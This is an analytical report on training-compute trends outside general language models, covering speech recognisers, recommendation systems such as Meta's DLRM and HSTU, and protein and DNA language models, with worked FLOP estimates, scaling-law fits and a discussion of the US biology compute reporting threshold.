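Other claims of human-level accuracy had been weaker. Deep Speech 2 had an error rate of 5.3% on LibriSpeech, a test of clearly read audiobooks, compared with the 5.8% its developers measured for people. By 2021 the best systems had reached 1.4%. Yet on other recordings, models trained on LibriSpeech made about twice as many errors as a person. Whisper and a version of wav2vec 2.0 both scored 2.7% on LibriSpeech, but across the full set of tests Whisper averaged 12.8% and wav2vec 2.0 29.3%. Testing only on LibriSpeech, the field's standard test,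 would have hidden much of the benefit of Whisper's broad training data.

Speech models have little room left to improve on LibriSpeech. *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026), by a team at the Chinese company Tencent, compares seven systems, the best of which has an error rate of 1.17% on that test. Alibaba's *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) reports that on some test sets, the remaining errors are mistakes in the reference transcripts. Speech recognition is still hard in other conditions, such as Chinese meetings recorded with distant microphones, where the best of the seven systems gets 21% of the characters wrong.

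### A larger speech-only model

The plateau in Epoch AI's list did not last. In November 2025, two months after the list ends, Meta published *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which describes a speech encoder with 6.5 billion parameters. It learned by the wav2vec 2.0 method from 4.3 million hours of recordings without transcripts. Training took a million steps with 17.6 hours of audio each, or 3.2 million positions at 20 milliseconds apiece:

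6 × 6.49e9 parameters × 3.17e6 positions × 1e6 steps = 1.2e23 FLOP

Fine-tuning on transcribed speech added no more than about 5% to the training compute. The total is 15 times the figure for ContextNet + Noisy Student and somewhat more than Epoch AI's figure for Llama 2-7B, a text model of similar size. It is about 180 times the operation count for HuBERT, or 3.3-fold growth a year over 4.4 years. Counted consistently, compute for the largest speech-only runs therefore kept growing, though more slowly than the fivefold a year of the largest language models.

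Meta used this compute where Whisper's results suggested it would still improve performance. The system covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no speech recogniser had supported before.

The list also lacks several speech models from the years between. *Omnilingual ASR* names Google's Universal Speech Model and Meta's XLS-R, each with about 2 billion parameters, as the largest earlier encoders of its kind. The list includes neither, and it also omits the 1-billion-parameter model in Meta's *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023), which trained for a million steps on 491,000 hours. Some of the apparent stall therefore comes from published models for which the list has no compute estimate. In an earlier count, Rahman and colleagues found seven models above 1e23 FLOP in 2024 that had not trained on language or text, and described them as using audio, image or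 game data. If any of them was an audio model, it is missing from the current list of notable models, because the largest entry labelled only as audio is AudioGen, a sound generator, at 9.5e21 FLOP.

### Speech models built on language models

Most of the newest speech recognisers with a published design start from a language model. An encoder turns the sound into vectors, a small adapter converts these into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model produces the transcript. Its earlier training on text helps it choose the more plausible name or phrase when two words sound alike. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* describes a general shift in the field towards this design.

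Alibaba gives no compute total in its account of the training, but its numbers allow a rough estimate for the larger of its two models. The encoder has 300 million parameters and learned from about 40 million hours of speech with machine-written transcripts, at 12.5 positions per second. The language model, Qwen3-1.7B, then trained on 3 trillion tokens of sound, images and text. Its earlier training on text alone isn't included in either number. Epoch AI's figure for the largest Qwen3 model implies about 36 trillion tokens, and if the small one saw as many, the three stages come to

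encoder, one pass over the data: 6 × 3e8 × 1.8e12 positions = 3.2e21 FLOP

joint training: 6 × 1.7e9 × 3e12 tokens = 3.1e22 FLOP

text pretraining: 6 × 1.7e9 × 3.6e13 tokens = 3.7e23 FLOP

The model's total training compute is about 4e23 FLOP, three times that of Meta's speech-only encoder, but about 90% of it is inherited from a text model. The model's own speech encoder trained on almost 60 times as many hours of audio as Whisper's dataset contained. One pass over that audio still took less compute than training Whisper, because the encoder is smaller and divides each second of sound into a quarter as many positions.

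Smaller projects rely even more on pretrained models. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) joins a 600-million-parameter encoder to the language model Qwen3-1.7B and uses 560,000 hours of transcribed speech, fewer than Whisper used. *FireRedASR2S* (2026) uses 200,000 hours with a pretrained text model.

Tencent's Hy ASR 3.0, from November 2026, is built on the company's Hy3 language model. Tencent trained the encoder on tens of millions of hours of speech, using a method derived from HuBERT's. For the next stage, it used several speech recognisers to transcribe a similar amount of web audio and combined their transcripts by voting. Tencent found that selecting and balancing these recordings gave better results with half the data. Its description of the training doesn't give the number of chips or training steps, so outsiders can't estimate the compute with any confidence.

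Some speech-only training runs could be undisclosed. Alibaba and ByteDance sell speech recognition as an online service, and a company can run such a service without publishing how it trained the model. But instead of training a large speech model privately, a company can add an encoder to a language model it already owns, and the designs published in 2026 suggest that developers usually prefer this. The general models that Epoch AI labels with speech, such as GPT-4o, also suggest this preference, though their compute totals don't show how much was used for sound.

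## Recommendation models

Recommendation models determine which posts, videos, products and advertisements people see online. Large companies run most of these models and publish little about how they train them. Epoch AI has a compute estimate for only one notable model that it labels as a recommendation model, Facebook's DLRM-2020. That model is dated May 2019 and used an estimated 4.0e18 FLOP. The language model XLNet, dated one day later, used about 1,500 times as much.

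Recommendation models took up more than half of Facebook's AI training cycles, according to *Understanding Training Efficiency of Deep Learning Recommendation Models at Scale* (Acun, Murphy and colleagues, 2020). The company's capacity for training them had quadrupled in 18 months. Part of the explanation is their unusual design, which needs a lot of memory and very little arithmetic.

### Embedding tables

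DLRM stands for deep learning recommendation model, a design that Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues (2019) introduced in a paper of that name. The model estimates the probability that a user will click on an item. Some of its inputs are categories, such as which user is looking and which page the item comes from. For each kind of category the model has an embedding table, where every row is a learned vector for one user, page or other category. Other inputs are numbers, such as how often people have clicked on the item, and a small network turns these into one more vector of the same length. The model then calculates the dot product of every pair of vectors,

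u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

which is large when long vectors point in similar directions. A second small network turns the results into a click probability.

After each batch of examples, training adjusts the two networks and the rows that the model looked up. All other rows stay as they were, so adding rows to a table doesn't make an example more expensive. Suppose a table has 4 billion rows of 250 numbers each, and one example uses 20 of those rows and a network with 1 million connections:

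parameters in the table = 4e9 × 250 = 1e12

parameters looked up = 20 × 250 = 5,000

training compute per example ≈ 6 × 1e6 = 6e6 FLOP

A dense language model with a trillion parameters would need 6e12 FLOP for every token, a million times as much.

Real systems are just as lopsided. Mudigere, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models*, describe a production model at Meta, Facebook's parent company, with 12 trillion parameters. They list it at 5 million FLOP per example. That probably covers only the forward pass, because the network's seven layers, with an average width of 490, have about 1.7 million connections. Training on an example would then take about 1.5e7 FLOP. On 128 A100 chips the system processed 1.7 million examples a second:

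1.7e6 × 1.5e7 = 2.6e13 FLOP per second

This is less than 0.1% of the chips' peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Another Meta model had only 793 billion parameters but a much larger network. On the same assumption, it reached about 6% of peak speed, still far below the usual 30–50%.

Both usual methods of estimating training compute therefore give overestimates here. Multiplying parameters by six would overstate the compute of the 12-trillion-parameter model by a factor of about 5 million. Counting chip-hours at 30% utilisation would overstate it by a factor of almost 500, and the smaller model's by a factor of about five. For the same reason, the share of Facebook's training cycles used by recommendation models is a poor guide to their share of operations. In 2020 the company still trained most of its recommendation models on ordinary CPU servers, which had enough memory for the tables.

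### Recommendation as a sequence

Enlarging the network in a DLRM brought little benefit. In Meta's tests, quality levelled off at about 200 billion parameters. Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, replaced the design with one closer to a language model, whose largest version had 1.5 trillion parameters. The new model treats a user's history as a sequence of items, each followed by the user's action: a video, "watched to the end", a post, "skipped". To rank a new item, the model adds it to the end of the sequence and predicts the user's next action.

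Meta's engineers called the architecture HSTU, for hierarchical sequential transduction unit. It removes the softmax from the transformer's attention. Softmax weights always add up to one, so they don't show whether a user has watched two cooking videos or fifty. Without the softmax, the number of related events still affects the result. On synthetic data, this change raised the share of cases in which the right item was among the top ten from 6.2% to 8.9%.

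Attention requires a lot of compute for long user histories, as it does for long videos. HSTU learns from many actions in one pass over a history, whereas the older method processed the history again for each item shown. HSTU also trains on shortened versions of most long histories. At one setting, this usually cut a sequence of 4,096 entries to 776 with almost no loss of quality.

Meta measures ranking quality by normalised entropy (NE):

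NE = model's prediction error ÷ error from always predicting the average rate

Both errors are cross-entropies, which penalise confident wrong predictions heavily, and lower is better. For the new models, Zhai and colleagues fitted

NE = 0.549 − 0.0053 ln C

where C is training compute in units of 1e15 FLOP per day. Ten times more compute thus lowers NE by about 0.012, and Meta considers a reduction of 0.001 significant. The relationship held over three orders of magnitude. Zhai and colleagues call it a power law, but the fitted curve is logarithmic. The two are hard to tell apart over this range and would give different forecasts far beyond it. With little compute, the old DLRMs could still do better, thanks to inputs that engineers had refined by hand over years.

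The gains carried over to live tests with real users, where the new ranking model raised Meta's main engagement measure by 12.4% and its main consumption measure by 4.4% compared with the DLRM in use. In a separate test of retrieval, the earlier stage that picks candidates from the whole catalogue, replacing the main DLRM raised the two measures by 5.1% and 1.9%.

Zhai and colleagues also tested a version that used only the content of items. In offline retrieval, the item a user went on to choose was among its top 100 suggestions 11.6% of the time, compared with 29.0% for the DLRM and 36.9% for the full new model. Knowing what a video is about helps much less than knowing who watched it, so a general model trained on text and images can't simply replace a recommendation model.

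### Training without an end

The training compute of a recommendation model has no natural final total. Developers first train the model on historical data, then keep updating it on user behavior after deployment. New items appear every minute and users' tastes change, so a model without updates would soon be out of date.

This matters for the best-known compute figure in the field. Zhai and colleagues report that their largest models used close to the training compute of GPT-3, but they reach that total by counting a full year of updates. Taking Epoch AI's figure for GPT-3, the daily amount is

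3.1e23 ÷ 365 = 8.5e20 FLOP

About 33 H100 chips running at 30% utilisation could supply this compute. The yearly total fairly measures the resources used, but part of that training only keeps the model current, whereas GPT-3's training went into a single finished model.

The growth rate also depends on the period chosen. From DLRM-2020 to Meta's 2024 models, compute grew about threefold a year if the later figure covers one day and elevenfold if it covers a year. A trend line for recommendation models would therefore mean little unless the compute for every model covered the same period.

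YouTube's engineers met the same problem in *PLUM* (2025), a study of recommenders built on Google's Gemini models. Language-model developers usually lower the learning rate towards the planned end of a run, but YouTube kept it constant, partly because its production training has no planned end. The study trained four models, with 110 million to 3 billion active parameters, on a week of data from July 2025. Each had already received 1e22 FLOP of continued pretraining, 2,500 times the figure for DLRM-2020. The study's compute figures exclude this pretraining. A full total would also include the compute inherited from the original Gemini training.

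### Response times and recent systems

A recommender has to return results while the user waits, often after scoring thousands of candidates. MLCommons, an industry group that runs hardware benchmarks, requires 99% of requests to finish within 80 milliseconds in its latest recommendation test, DLRMv3. It puts the compute per candidate at 260 billion FLOP, 6,500 times as much as in the previous version three years earlier.

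That comparison exaggerates the change. The 260 billion FLOP are the cost of processing one user's history of about 7,000 events, and the system does this once for all 2,000 candidates. Divided among them, it comes to

2.6e11 ÷ 2,000 = 1.3e8 FLOP

or about three times the previous version's 40 million, plus some work specific to each candidate. Sharing work in this way let Meta deploy a ranking model 285 times as complex as its DLRM that still handled 1.5 to 3 times as many requests per second. The arithmetic capacity that DLRMs left idle probably helped too.

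Later work at Meta aimed to get more quality from each operation. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes ULTRA-HSTU, which compares each event with a limited set of others instead of the whole history. Some of its layers process only the most recent events. The table compares it with the original design on Meta's data. Changes in NE are relative to the first row, and Ding and colleagues regard a change of 0.03–0.05% as significant.

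| Model | Events in history | Layers | Training FLOP per example | Change in NE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSTU | 3,072 | 6 | 8.5e10 | – |
| HSTU | 8,192 | 11 | 7.4e11 | −0.34% |
| HSTU | 16,384 | 10 | 1.6e12 | −0.44% |
| ULTRA-HSTU | 3,072 | 14 | 1.2e11 | 0.00% |
| ULTRA-HSTU | 8,192 | 18 | 4.1e11 | −0.58% |
| ULTRA-HSTU | 16,384 | 18 | 6.4e11 | −0.78% |

With the longest histories, the new design improved NE almost twice as much as the old one while using 60% less training compute. It also needed 91% less compute to make a prediction. In 30-day live tests against the earlier HSTU, it raised a consumption measure by 4.1% and engagement measures by 2.3% to 8.2%. These gains came on top of those from the first switch to HSTU, so new designs were still improving results in 2026.

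Other companies have adopted similar designs. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) lists OneRec, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, among systems that use one transformer for both retrieval and ranking. *GEMs* (2026) reports that offline retrieval in another Kuaishou system improved steadily as the model grew.

Developers have also begun to use scaling laws to plan experiments, like language-model developers. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) tests whether small runs can show if a new input will help a full-size model. The runs used between a tenth and all of the training data, with smaller embedding vectors at the lower end. Error changed predictably with scale, whether the new input improved the model or made it worse. The range was narrow compared with the ten-thousandfold gap across which OpenAI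 forecast GPT-4's loss.

### How large the domain really was

A recommender that serves billions of people passes Epoch AI's notability threshold of a million monthly users, but it also needs a compute estimate to appear in the compute trend. Epoch AI depends on what companies make public for these estimates. Outsiders can't produce their own by repeating the training, because the data record what individual users did. Naumov and colleagues found few public datasets in 2019. MLCommons later found none with long enough histories and enough items, so it generated artificial data for 5 million users and a billion items.

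These systems also use resources beyond arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues (2021) reported that Meta had exabytes of recommendation training data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The amount had more than doubled in two years, and storing and preparing the data for a model could take more power than training it.

The public evidence is enough to show that DLRM-2020 is not representative of training compute in the domain. At the speed reported in 2021, Meta's 793-billion-parameter model would have used as much compute in about half an hour as DLRM-2020 used in total. By 2024, a year of training used almost 80,000 times DLRM-2020's total.

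Recommendation models still used far less training compute than the largest language models. In February 2024, Gemini 1.0 Ultra's training compute was about 160 times what Meta's largest recommenders used in a year. ULTRA-HSTU, which Meta trained on "multiple hundreds" of H100s, probably narrowed the gap with language models of that generation. A hundred H100s running all year at 30% utilisation would supply 9.4e23 FLOP, so 200 to 500 would supply about 2e24 to 5e24 FLOP, which is 100 to 250 times less than Grok 4 used. Meta uses more compute than this for recommendation overall, because it trains separate models for its news feed, search and other services.

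## Biology models

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, using one letter for each of the 20 common amino acids, and write DNA using four letters. Two groups of models learn from these sequences. Researchers train protein and DNA language models to predict missing or next letters in very large collections of sequences, then adapt them to many tasks. They train specialised predictors for one task, such as predicting a protein's shape, using examples with known answers.

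In 2020 the protein language model ESM1b and the structure predictor AlphaFold 2 took similar amounts of compute to train. ESM3, the largest protein language model as of mid-2024, took 27 times as much compute as AlphaFold 3. Epoch AI estimated the table's figures up to 2024, and the developers reported the later ones.

| Model | Developer | Date | Group | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
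| ESM1b | Facebook | 2020 | Protein language model | 5.1e21 |
| ESM2-15B | Meta | Jul 2022 | Protein language model | 7.4e22 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | BioMap, Tsinghua University | Jul 2023 | Protein language model | 6.2e23 |
| ESM3 | EvolutionaryScale | Jun 2024 | Protein language model | 1.1e24 |
| Evo 2 | Arc Institute and partners | Feb 2025 | DNA language model | 2.25e24 |
| EDEN | Basecamp Research | Jan 2026 | DNA language model | 1.95e24 |
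| ESMC-6B | Biohub | May 2026 | Protein language model | 2.4e23 |
| AlphaFold 2 | DeepMind | Nov 2020 | Specialised | 3.0e21 |
| AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Specialised | 4.1e22 |

### How the two groups learn

Most of the ESM models learn by filling gaps. The developer hides some of a protein's amino acids, often 15%, and the network gives a probability for each of the 20 candidates at every gap. Training reduces

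−Σ log p(hidden amino acid | visible amino acids)

summed over the gaps. This teaches the network some biology because mutations that ruin a protein tend to die out. If two amino acids touch in the folded chain, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, and a network that fills gaps well has picked up on such pairs. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian*, which introduces the ESMC models, measures this by fitting a simple statistical model to the network's internal values. For a protein of L amino acids, Biohub takes the L pairs that look most likely to touch and counts the share that really do.

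Evo 2 predicts the next letter of DNA instead. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describe a network with 40.3 billion parameters that trained on 9.3 trillion letters. The usual operation count gives the total they report:

6 × 4.03e10 × 9.3e12 = 2.25e24 FLOP

Most of Evo 2's training used passages of 1,024 DNA letters. Later stages lengthened them to as many as 1 million so the model could connect distant parts of a genome. Much of the DNA in plants and animals lies outside genes, and early tests on raw genomes gave poor results. Brixi and colleagues therefore took more passages from in and around genes, and gave errors in repetitive DNA a tenth of the normal weight. Researchers can judge a mutation by comparing the probabilities Evo 2 gives to the sequence with and without it.

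AlphaFold 2 starts from a protein's sequence and an alignment of related sequences from other species. The alignment shows which positions tend to change together, which suggests that they are close to each other in the folded protein. The network refines an estimate for every pair of amino acids and converts the result into coordinates. Training reduces the difference between the predicted structure and one measured in the laboratory.

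To update one pair, AlphaFold 2 looks at every possible third amino acid, so the work grows with the cube of the protein's length. The shortcut of six operations per parameter would therefore give a figure that is far too low, and the estimate has to come from the hardware. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 64 TPU chips for about 11 days. At 40% utilisation that gives

64 chips × 11 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.23e14 × 0.4 = 3.0e21 FLOP

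which equals Epoch AI's figure.

ESMFold2 combines a protein language model with a structure predictor. Biohub, a non-profit research institute that took over EvolutionaryScale, released it in May 2026. The language model, ESMC-6B, is kept fixed, and an added network turns its internal values into a structure. Biohub's *ESMC 6B hf* lists 2.37e23 FLOP for the language model alone. Counting inherited compute, as Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* does, ESMFold2's total is at least six times AlphaFold 3's, though nearly all of that may come from ESMC-6B.

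The language model seems to help most where alignments are uninformative. Antibodies mutate so fast that related sequences give little information about their shape, and AlphaFold tends to do poorly on them, according to Latent Space's *ESM*. Biohub (2026) reports that ESMFold2, without alignments, correctly predicted how an antibody binds its target more often than AlphaFold 3. With the same alignments as AlphaFold 3, it also did better on protein interactions in general. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the language-model approach, because the training data included structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted.

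Many smaller projects also benefit from the compute used to train an existing model. In a 2026 survey of 1,196 biology models released since September 2024, Epoch AI found that 253 were fine-tuned versions of existing models, 58 of them from the ESM-2 family.

### The slowdown after 2021

According to Villalobos and Atanasov of Epoch AI, the training compute of biology models grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly afterwards. To measure this growth, Epoch AI started with 163 models that had a compute estimate and kept only those that were among the four largest in their group when they appeared, which left 18 language models and 17 specialised ones. It then fitted a line to each group, allowing the slope to change once.

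| | Protein and DNA language models | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the bend | May 2021 | May 2022 |
| 90% interval for the date | Dec 2020 to Oct 2022 | Jan 2020 to Nov 2022 |
| Growth per year after the bend | 3.7× | 2.2× |
| 90% interval for growth | 2.0× to 6.0× | 1.1× to 7.4× |

The evidence for a bend in the trend is weak. Epoch AI compared straight and bent trend lines using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises complexity. A bend improved the score by 2.1 for language models and by 6.7 for specialised models. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 2 is barely worth mentioning and one above 6 is strong. But when Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, the 90% intervals in both groups ran from an improvement of almost 40 to a worsening of about 4, so a straight line fit better in some resamples. For the largest general language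 models, a bend improved a similar score by about 15.

The growth rates also depend on how many models count as leading. With the ten largest at each date, growth after the bend falls to 2.7-fold a year for language models and rises to 4.3-fold for specialised ones, so the specialised models become the faster-growing group. But the interval for that group then runs from 0.3 to 22, which makes the estimate almost uninformative. Data from before 2020 are also sparse. Epoch AI doesn't attribute the slowdown to missing data, because it thinks it probably didn't miss any models far above the trend.

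Epoch AI's earlier *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* (early 2024) reached a very different result, finding that compute grew 8- to 10-fold a year from 2018 to 2023. It fitted one straight line to models from those years, after dropping the smallest 20% to 40% in each 12-month period. The line averages the early rise with any later changes, and it includes many models that used far less compute than the largest.

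The two results can both be right. Ninefold growth for six years multiplies compute by about 530,000. If growth was 3.7-fold for the last 2.6 of those years, that period accounts for a factor of 30. The first 3.4 years must then supply a factor of almost 18,000:

(530,000 ÷ 30)^(1 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 18

Eighteenfold annual growth is high but possible in a field that began with tiny models. The first general transformer language models grew about tenfold a year from a larger base. The calculation is rough because the two studies selected their models differently, but the figure of 8 to 10 is still a poor guide to growth after 2021.

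### Distance from the largest language models

The slowdown didn't make protein language models fall behind general ones, at least until 2024. The table compares prominent biology models with the general language model that had used the most training compute at the time.

| Date | Biology model | General language model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | ESM1b | GPT-3 | 60 |
| Mid-2022 | ESM2-15B | Minerva | 36 |
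| Mid-2023 | xTrimoPGLM-100B | GPT-4 | 34 |
| Mid-2024 | ESM3 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 45 |
| Feb 2025 | Evo 2 | Grok 3 | 155 |
| Jul 2025 | Evo 2 | Grok 4 | 220 |

Training compute rose about 215-fold from ESM1b to ESM3 and 160-fold from GPT-3 to Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Using ESM1b somewhat overstates the early gap between language and protein models, since ProtT5-XXL, another protein model from about that time, had already passed 1e22 FLOP. Even so, the ratio of language to protein compute stayed between 34 and 60 over four years, which suggests that compute for the two kinds of model grew at similar rates.

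The ratio more than tripled between mid-2024 and February 2025, mostly because Grok 3 used seven times as much compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Biology models have not had a comparable jump since. EDEN, announced eleven months after Evo 2, used slightly less compute. Basecamp Research called it comparable in scale to "GPT-4 class models", but Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-4 is about 11 times higher. ESMC-6B used even less compute than EDEN, and a Biohub engineer says in Benchling's *Behind the Model* that the team built it about a year and a half before its release.

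### Sequence stocks and redundancy

Epoch AI's 2026 survey concludes that data availability and quality limit biology models more than compute does. This conclusion is a judgement rather than a measurement, and only a small share of the surveyed models had a compute estimate. But the amount of protein data sets a rough limit on how large a training run can usefully be.

In early 2024, Epoch AI put the stock in the main public databases at about 7 billion protein sequences. With 200 amino acids in an average sequence and one token for each, that is 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla had trained on the same number of tokens of text. A protein model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters that saw every known sequence once would have taken

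6 × 7e10 × 1.4e12 = 5.9e23 FLOP

or slightly less than xTrimoPGLM-100B. To go much further, a developer has to find more sequences, show the model the same ones repeatedly or build a network that is large for its data. ESM3 had 98 billion parameters and 771 billion distinct tokens. Its total of 1.07e24 FLOP implies that it processed about 1.8 trillion tokens, so it must have gone through the data more than twice.

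DNA data is more plentiful than protein data. The dataset used to train Evo 2 contains 8.8 trillion letters, and this abundance helps explain why the two largest training compute totals belong to DNA models. DNA carries less information about proteins per letter, though, because a gene uses three letters for each amino acid and much of a genome doesn't code for proteins.

Many protein sequences are also near copies of each other. The UniRef database has a version called UniRef100, which merges only identical sequences, and another called UniRef50, which keeps one representative of each group of sequences that are at least about 50% identical. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) shows that UniRef100 has grown much faster than UniRef50 since 2011, so newly added sequences increasingly resemble old ones.

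Spinner and colleagues tested whether growth in the UniRef100 protein database improved the models trained on it. They used 14 versions of a small model, AMPLIFY, which another group had trained on each yearly version of the database from 2011 to 2024. They had each model predict how mutations affect proteins in 213 sets of laboratory measurements, and scored the predictions by rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship. The best year's model averaged 0.38, and results got worse from 2018 to 2021 although the database kept growing.

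Results varied widely around the average, tending to improve for proteins with many known relatives and to stagnate or decline for those with few. For one well-studied bacterial enzyme, β-lactamase, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6 over a decade of added sequences. A simple regression trained on a single laboratory dataset for the same enzyme also reached about 0.6, whichever year's model it was built on.

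Spinner and colleagues conclude that the data have not reached saturation, because the results still depend on which sequences each version contains. The experiment supports the weaker claim that more sequences of the usual kind don't reliably improve performance on this task, at least for a small model with only one training run for each yearly version of the data.

### Scaling laws for proteins

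How much a protein model gains from extra compute depends partly on how the developer divides it between a larger network and more data. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, trained more than 300 models with up to 10.7 billion parameters to find the best split. For a training budget of C, the best number of parameters N and tokens D followed

next-letter prediction: N ∝ C^0.578, D ∝ C^0.422

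gap filling: N ∝ C^0.776, D ∝ C^0.230

With ten times the compute, a model that predicts the next letter should be about four times as large and be trained on almost three times as much data. A model that fills in missing letters should be six times as large and be trained on only 1.7 times as much data.

These results allow a rough estimate of how fast compute could grow if new sequences were the only limit. MGnify, a large database of proteins from environmental samples, grew by 20% between 2022 and 2023. If all the data grew at that rate and models saw each sequence once, compute could grow each year by

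next-letter prediction: 1.2^(1 ÷ 0.422) ≈ 1.5

gap filling: 1.2^(1 ÷ 0.230) ≈ 2.2

Both rates are below the 3.7-fold growth that Epoch AI measured. Developers could exceed them for a while because, in early 2024, the stock was still almost ten times what the largest runs had used.

Additional compute improved protein models less than language models. Cheng and colleagues estimated that ten times more compute lowered prediction error by about 6% for models that predict the next amino acid and 7.5% for those that fill in missing ones, compared with 11% for language models in OpenAI's 2020 study. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because evolution tolerates many substitutions and no model could predict every amino acid. A small drop in error may still mean that a model captures something useful about protein structure.

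A gap-filling model with 3 billion parameters was trained on 200 billion tokens from UniRef50, which meant repeating the same 15 billion tokens about 13 times. It began to memorise them, and its predictions for unfamiliar proteins got worse. Next-letter models didn't overfit in this way, but they improved little when made larger. Meta had trained the ESM-2 models for about 45 passes over a similar dataset, and Cheng and colleagues note that increasing their size from 3 billion to 15 billion parameters made only a marginal difference.

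Adding proteins from environmental samples removed the overfitting. The new dataset had 939 million sequences and 194 billion tokens. It was about a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole stock because Cheng and colleagues removed closely related sequences. They expect looser filtering to leave at least 600 billion distinct tokens.

They then used the scaling law to redesign the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2. With the same 1.7e22 FLOP, they trained a 10.7-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens instead of a trillion. The new model did modestly better than ESM-2 on seven of eight tasks. Its accuracy in sorting proteins into 1,195 types of fold was 0.72, up from 0.69, and both models scored 0.91 on predicting which amino acids touch.

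The best split matters less than these exponents suggest. A network with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on about five passes through the new dataset, did almost as well as the larger one for the same compute. Its perplexity on unfamiliar proteins, roughly the number of amino acids it was choosing between, was 10.33, compared with 10.21 for the larger network. Smaller networks also take less compute to run, so a biology lab has little reason to prefer the larger one.

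### Evidence that larger models still help

Results from the ESMC models suggest that the plateau in ESM-2 came from its data. Biohub trained the ESMC models on 2.8 billion sequences, far more than Meta used for ESM-2. The 600-million-parameter version comes close to ESM2-15B at predicting contacts, with less than a third of the training compute. ESMC-6B, trained with three times as much compute as ESM2-15B, clearly outperforms it.

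Biohub forecast these results from smaller runs and describes "non-diminishing returns" up to 6 billion parameters. Contact precision rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points, and each further point required more additional compute than the last.

ESMC's results also indicate that repeating data is less harmful when the data is varied. Each model processed 6.2 trillion tokens, which is about eight passes over the dataset if its sequences are about as long as ESM3's. The 6-billion-parameter model still improved as forecast.

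*Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* describes ProGen3, a family of models from Profluent, a California protein design company. The largest has 46 billion parameters and was trained on 1.5 trillion tokens from 3.4 billion proteins. Training a dense model of that size on the same number of tokens would take 4.1e23 FLOP. ProGen3 uses only part of its network for each token, and Profluent's *Introducing ProGen3* mentions a fourfold speed-up from this design, so the actual total is probably closer to 1e23 FLOP.

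Larger ProGen3 models generated a wider variety of proteins that worked in the laboratory. They also improved faster when Profluent trained them further on laboratory measurements, according to *Biotech startup Profluent says it has discovered AI ‘scaling laws’* (Kahn, 2025). Tests of mutation effects or contacts might miss both advantages. A very large model may therefore be more useful to a company inventing new proteins than to a biologist scoring known ones.

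Profluent's founder, Ali Madani, also disputes that data are running out. He told Kahn in April 2025 that the company had access to 80 billion protein sequences and expected to double that soon. The current figure is more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate of the public stock. Madani didn't say how many of the sequences are near copies, and his company pitches investors on the benefits of scale.

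Basecamp Research makes a similar case for DNA. It collected samples at more than 150 sites in 28 countries and trained EDEN on the resulting data, which include some 10 billion genes the company describes as new to science. Its *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* compares three network designs at several sizes and finds that the quality and diversity of the data matter as much as model size. The transformer gained most from scale, whereas Brixi and colleagues had found that Evo 2's mixture of attention and convolutions improved faster with compute than a transformer did. Basecamp used microbial samples, while Brixi and colleagues used genomes from all forms of life, so the difference in data may partly explain the disagreement.

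The favourable results mostly come from developers who had found new sequences, and the discouraging ones from models that reused the standard databases. This pattern fits the view that a lack of varied data limits growth more than the networks do. Biohub, the US Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and other funders have now committed almost $2 billion to producing biological data for AI models.

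The data shortage is worse for specialised predictors. The Protein Data Bank, the main archive of measured structures, held about 213,000 entries in early 2024 and was growing by 6.5% a year. Developers can add structures predicted by other models, as Biohub did, but the new model then also learns the earlier models' mistakes.

### The US reporting threshold

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that set a separate compute threshold for biology models. Companies had to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 1e26 operations, or with more than 1e23 if it used "primarily biological sequence data". The reports had to cover security and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department issued its own definition.

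In early 2024, Epoch AI found only one model whose training compute exceeded the biology threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, used six times the threshold, but its developers were Chinese, so the order probably wouldn't have applied to them. More than a dozen other models were below the threshold by less than a factor of ten. ESM3, released that June, used ten times the threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a month before the release of Evo 2, which used 22 times the threshold.

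A separate compute threshold for biology models covers some that a general threshold would miss. Evo 2, for example, was trained with about 1/44 of the general threshold of 1e26 FLOP. But a fixed threshold soon covers ordinary projects too. The cluster of 1,008 Nvidia chips that Basecamp used for EDEN could reach the biology threshold of 1e23 FLOP in about four days at 30% utilisation.

The word "primarily" excluded models trained on some biological data but mostly on other data. Galactica, Meta's 2022 language model for science, used more than 1e23 FLOP and trained on some protein and DNA data, but mostly on text. A general model of 1e25 FLOP typically trains on around 10 trillion tokens. Even if these included every known protein sequence, at 1.4 trillion tokens, biology would make up only about a seventh of the training data.

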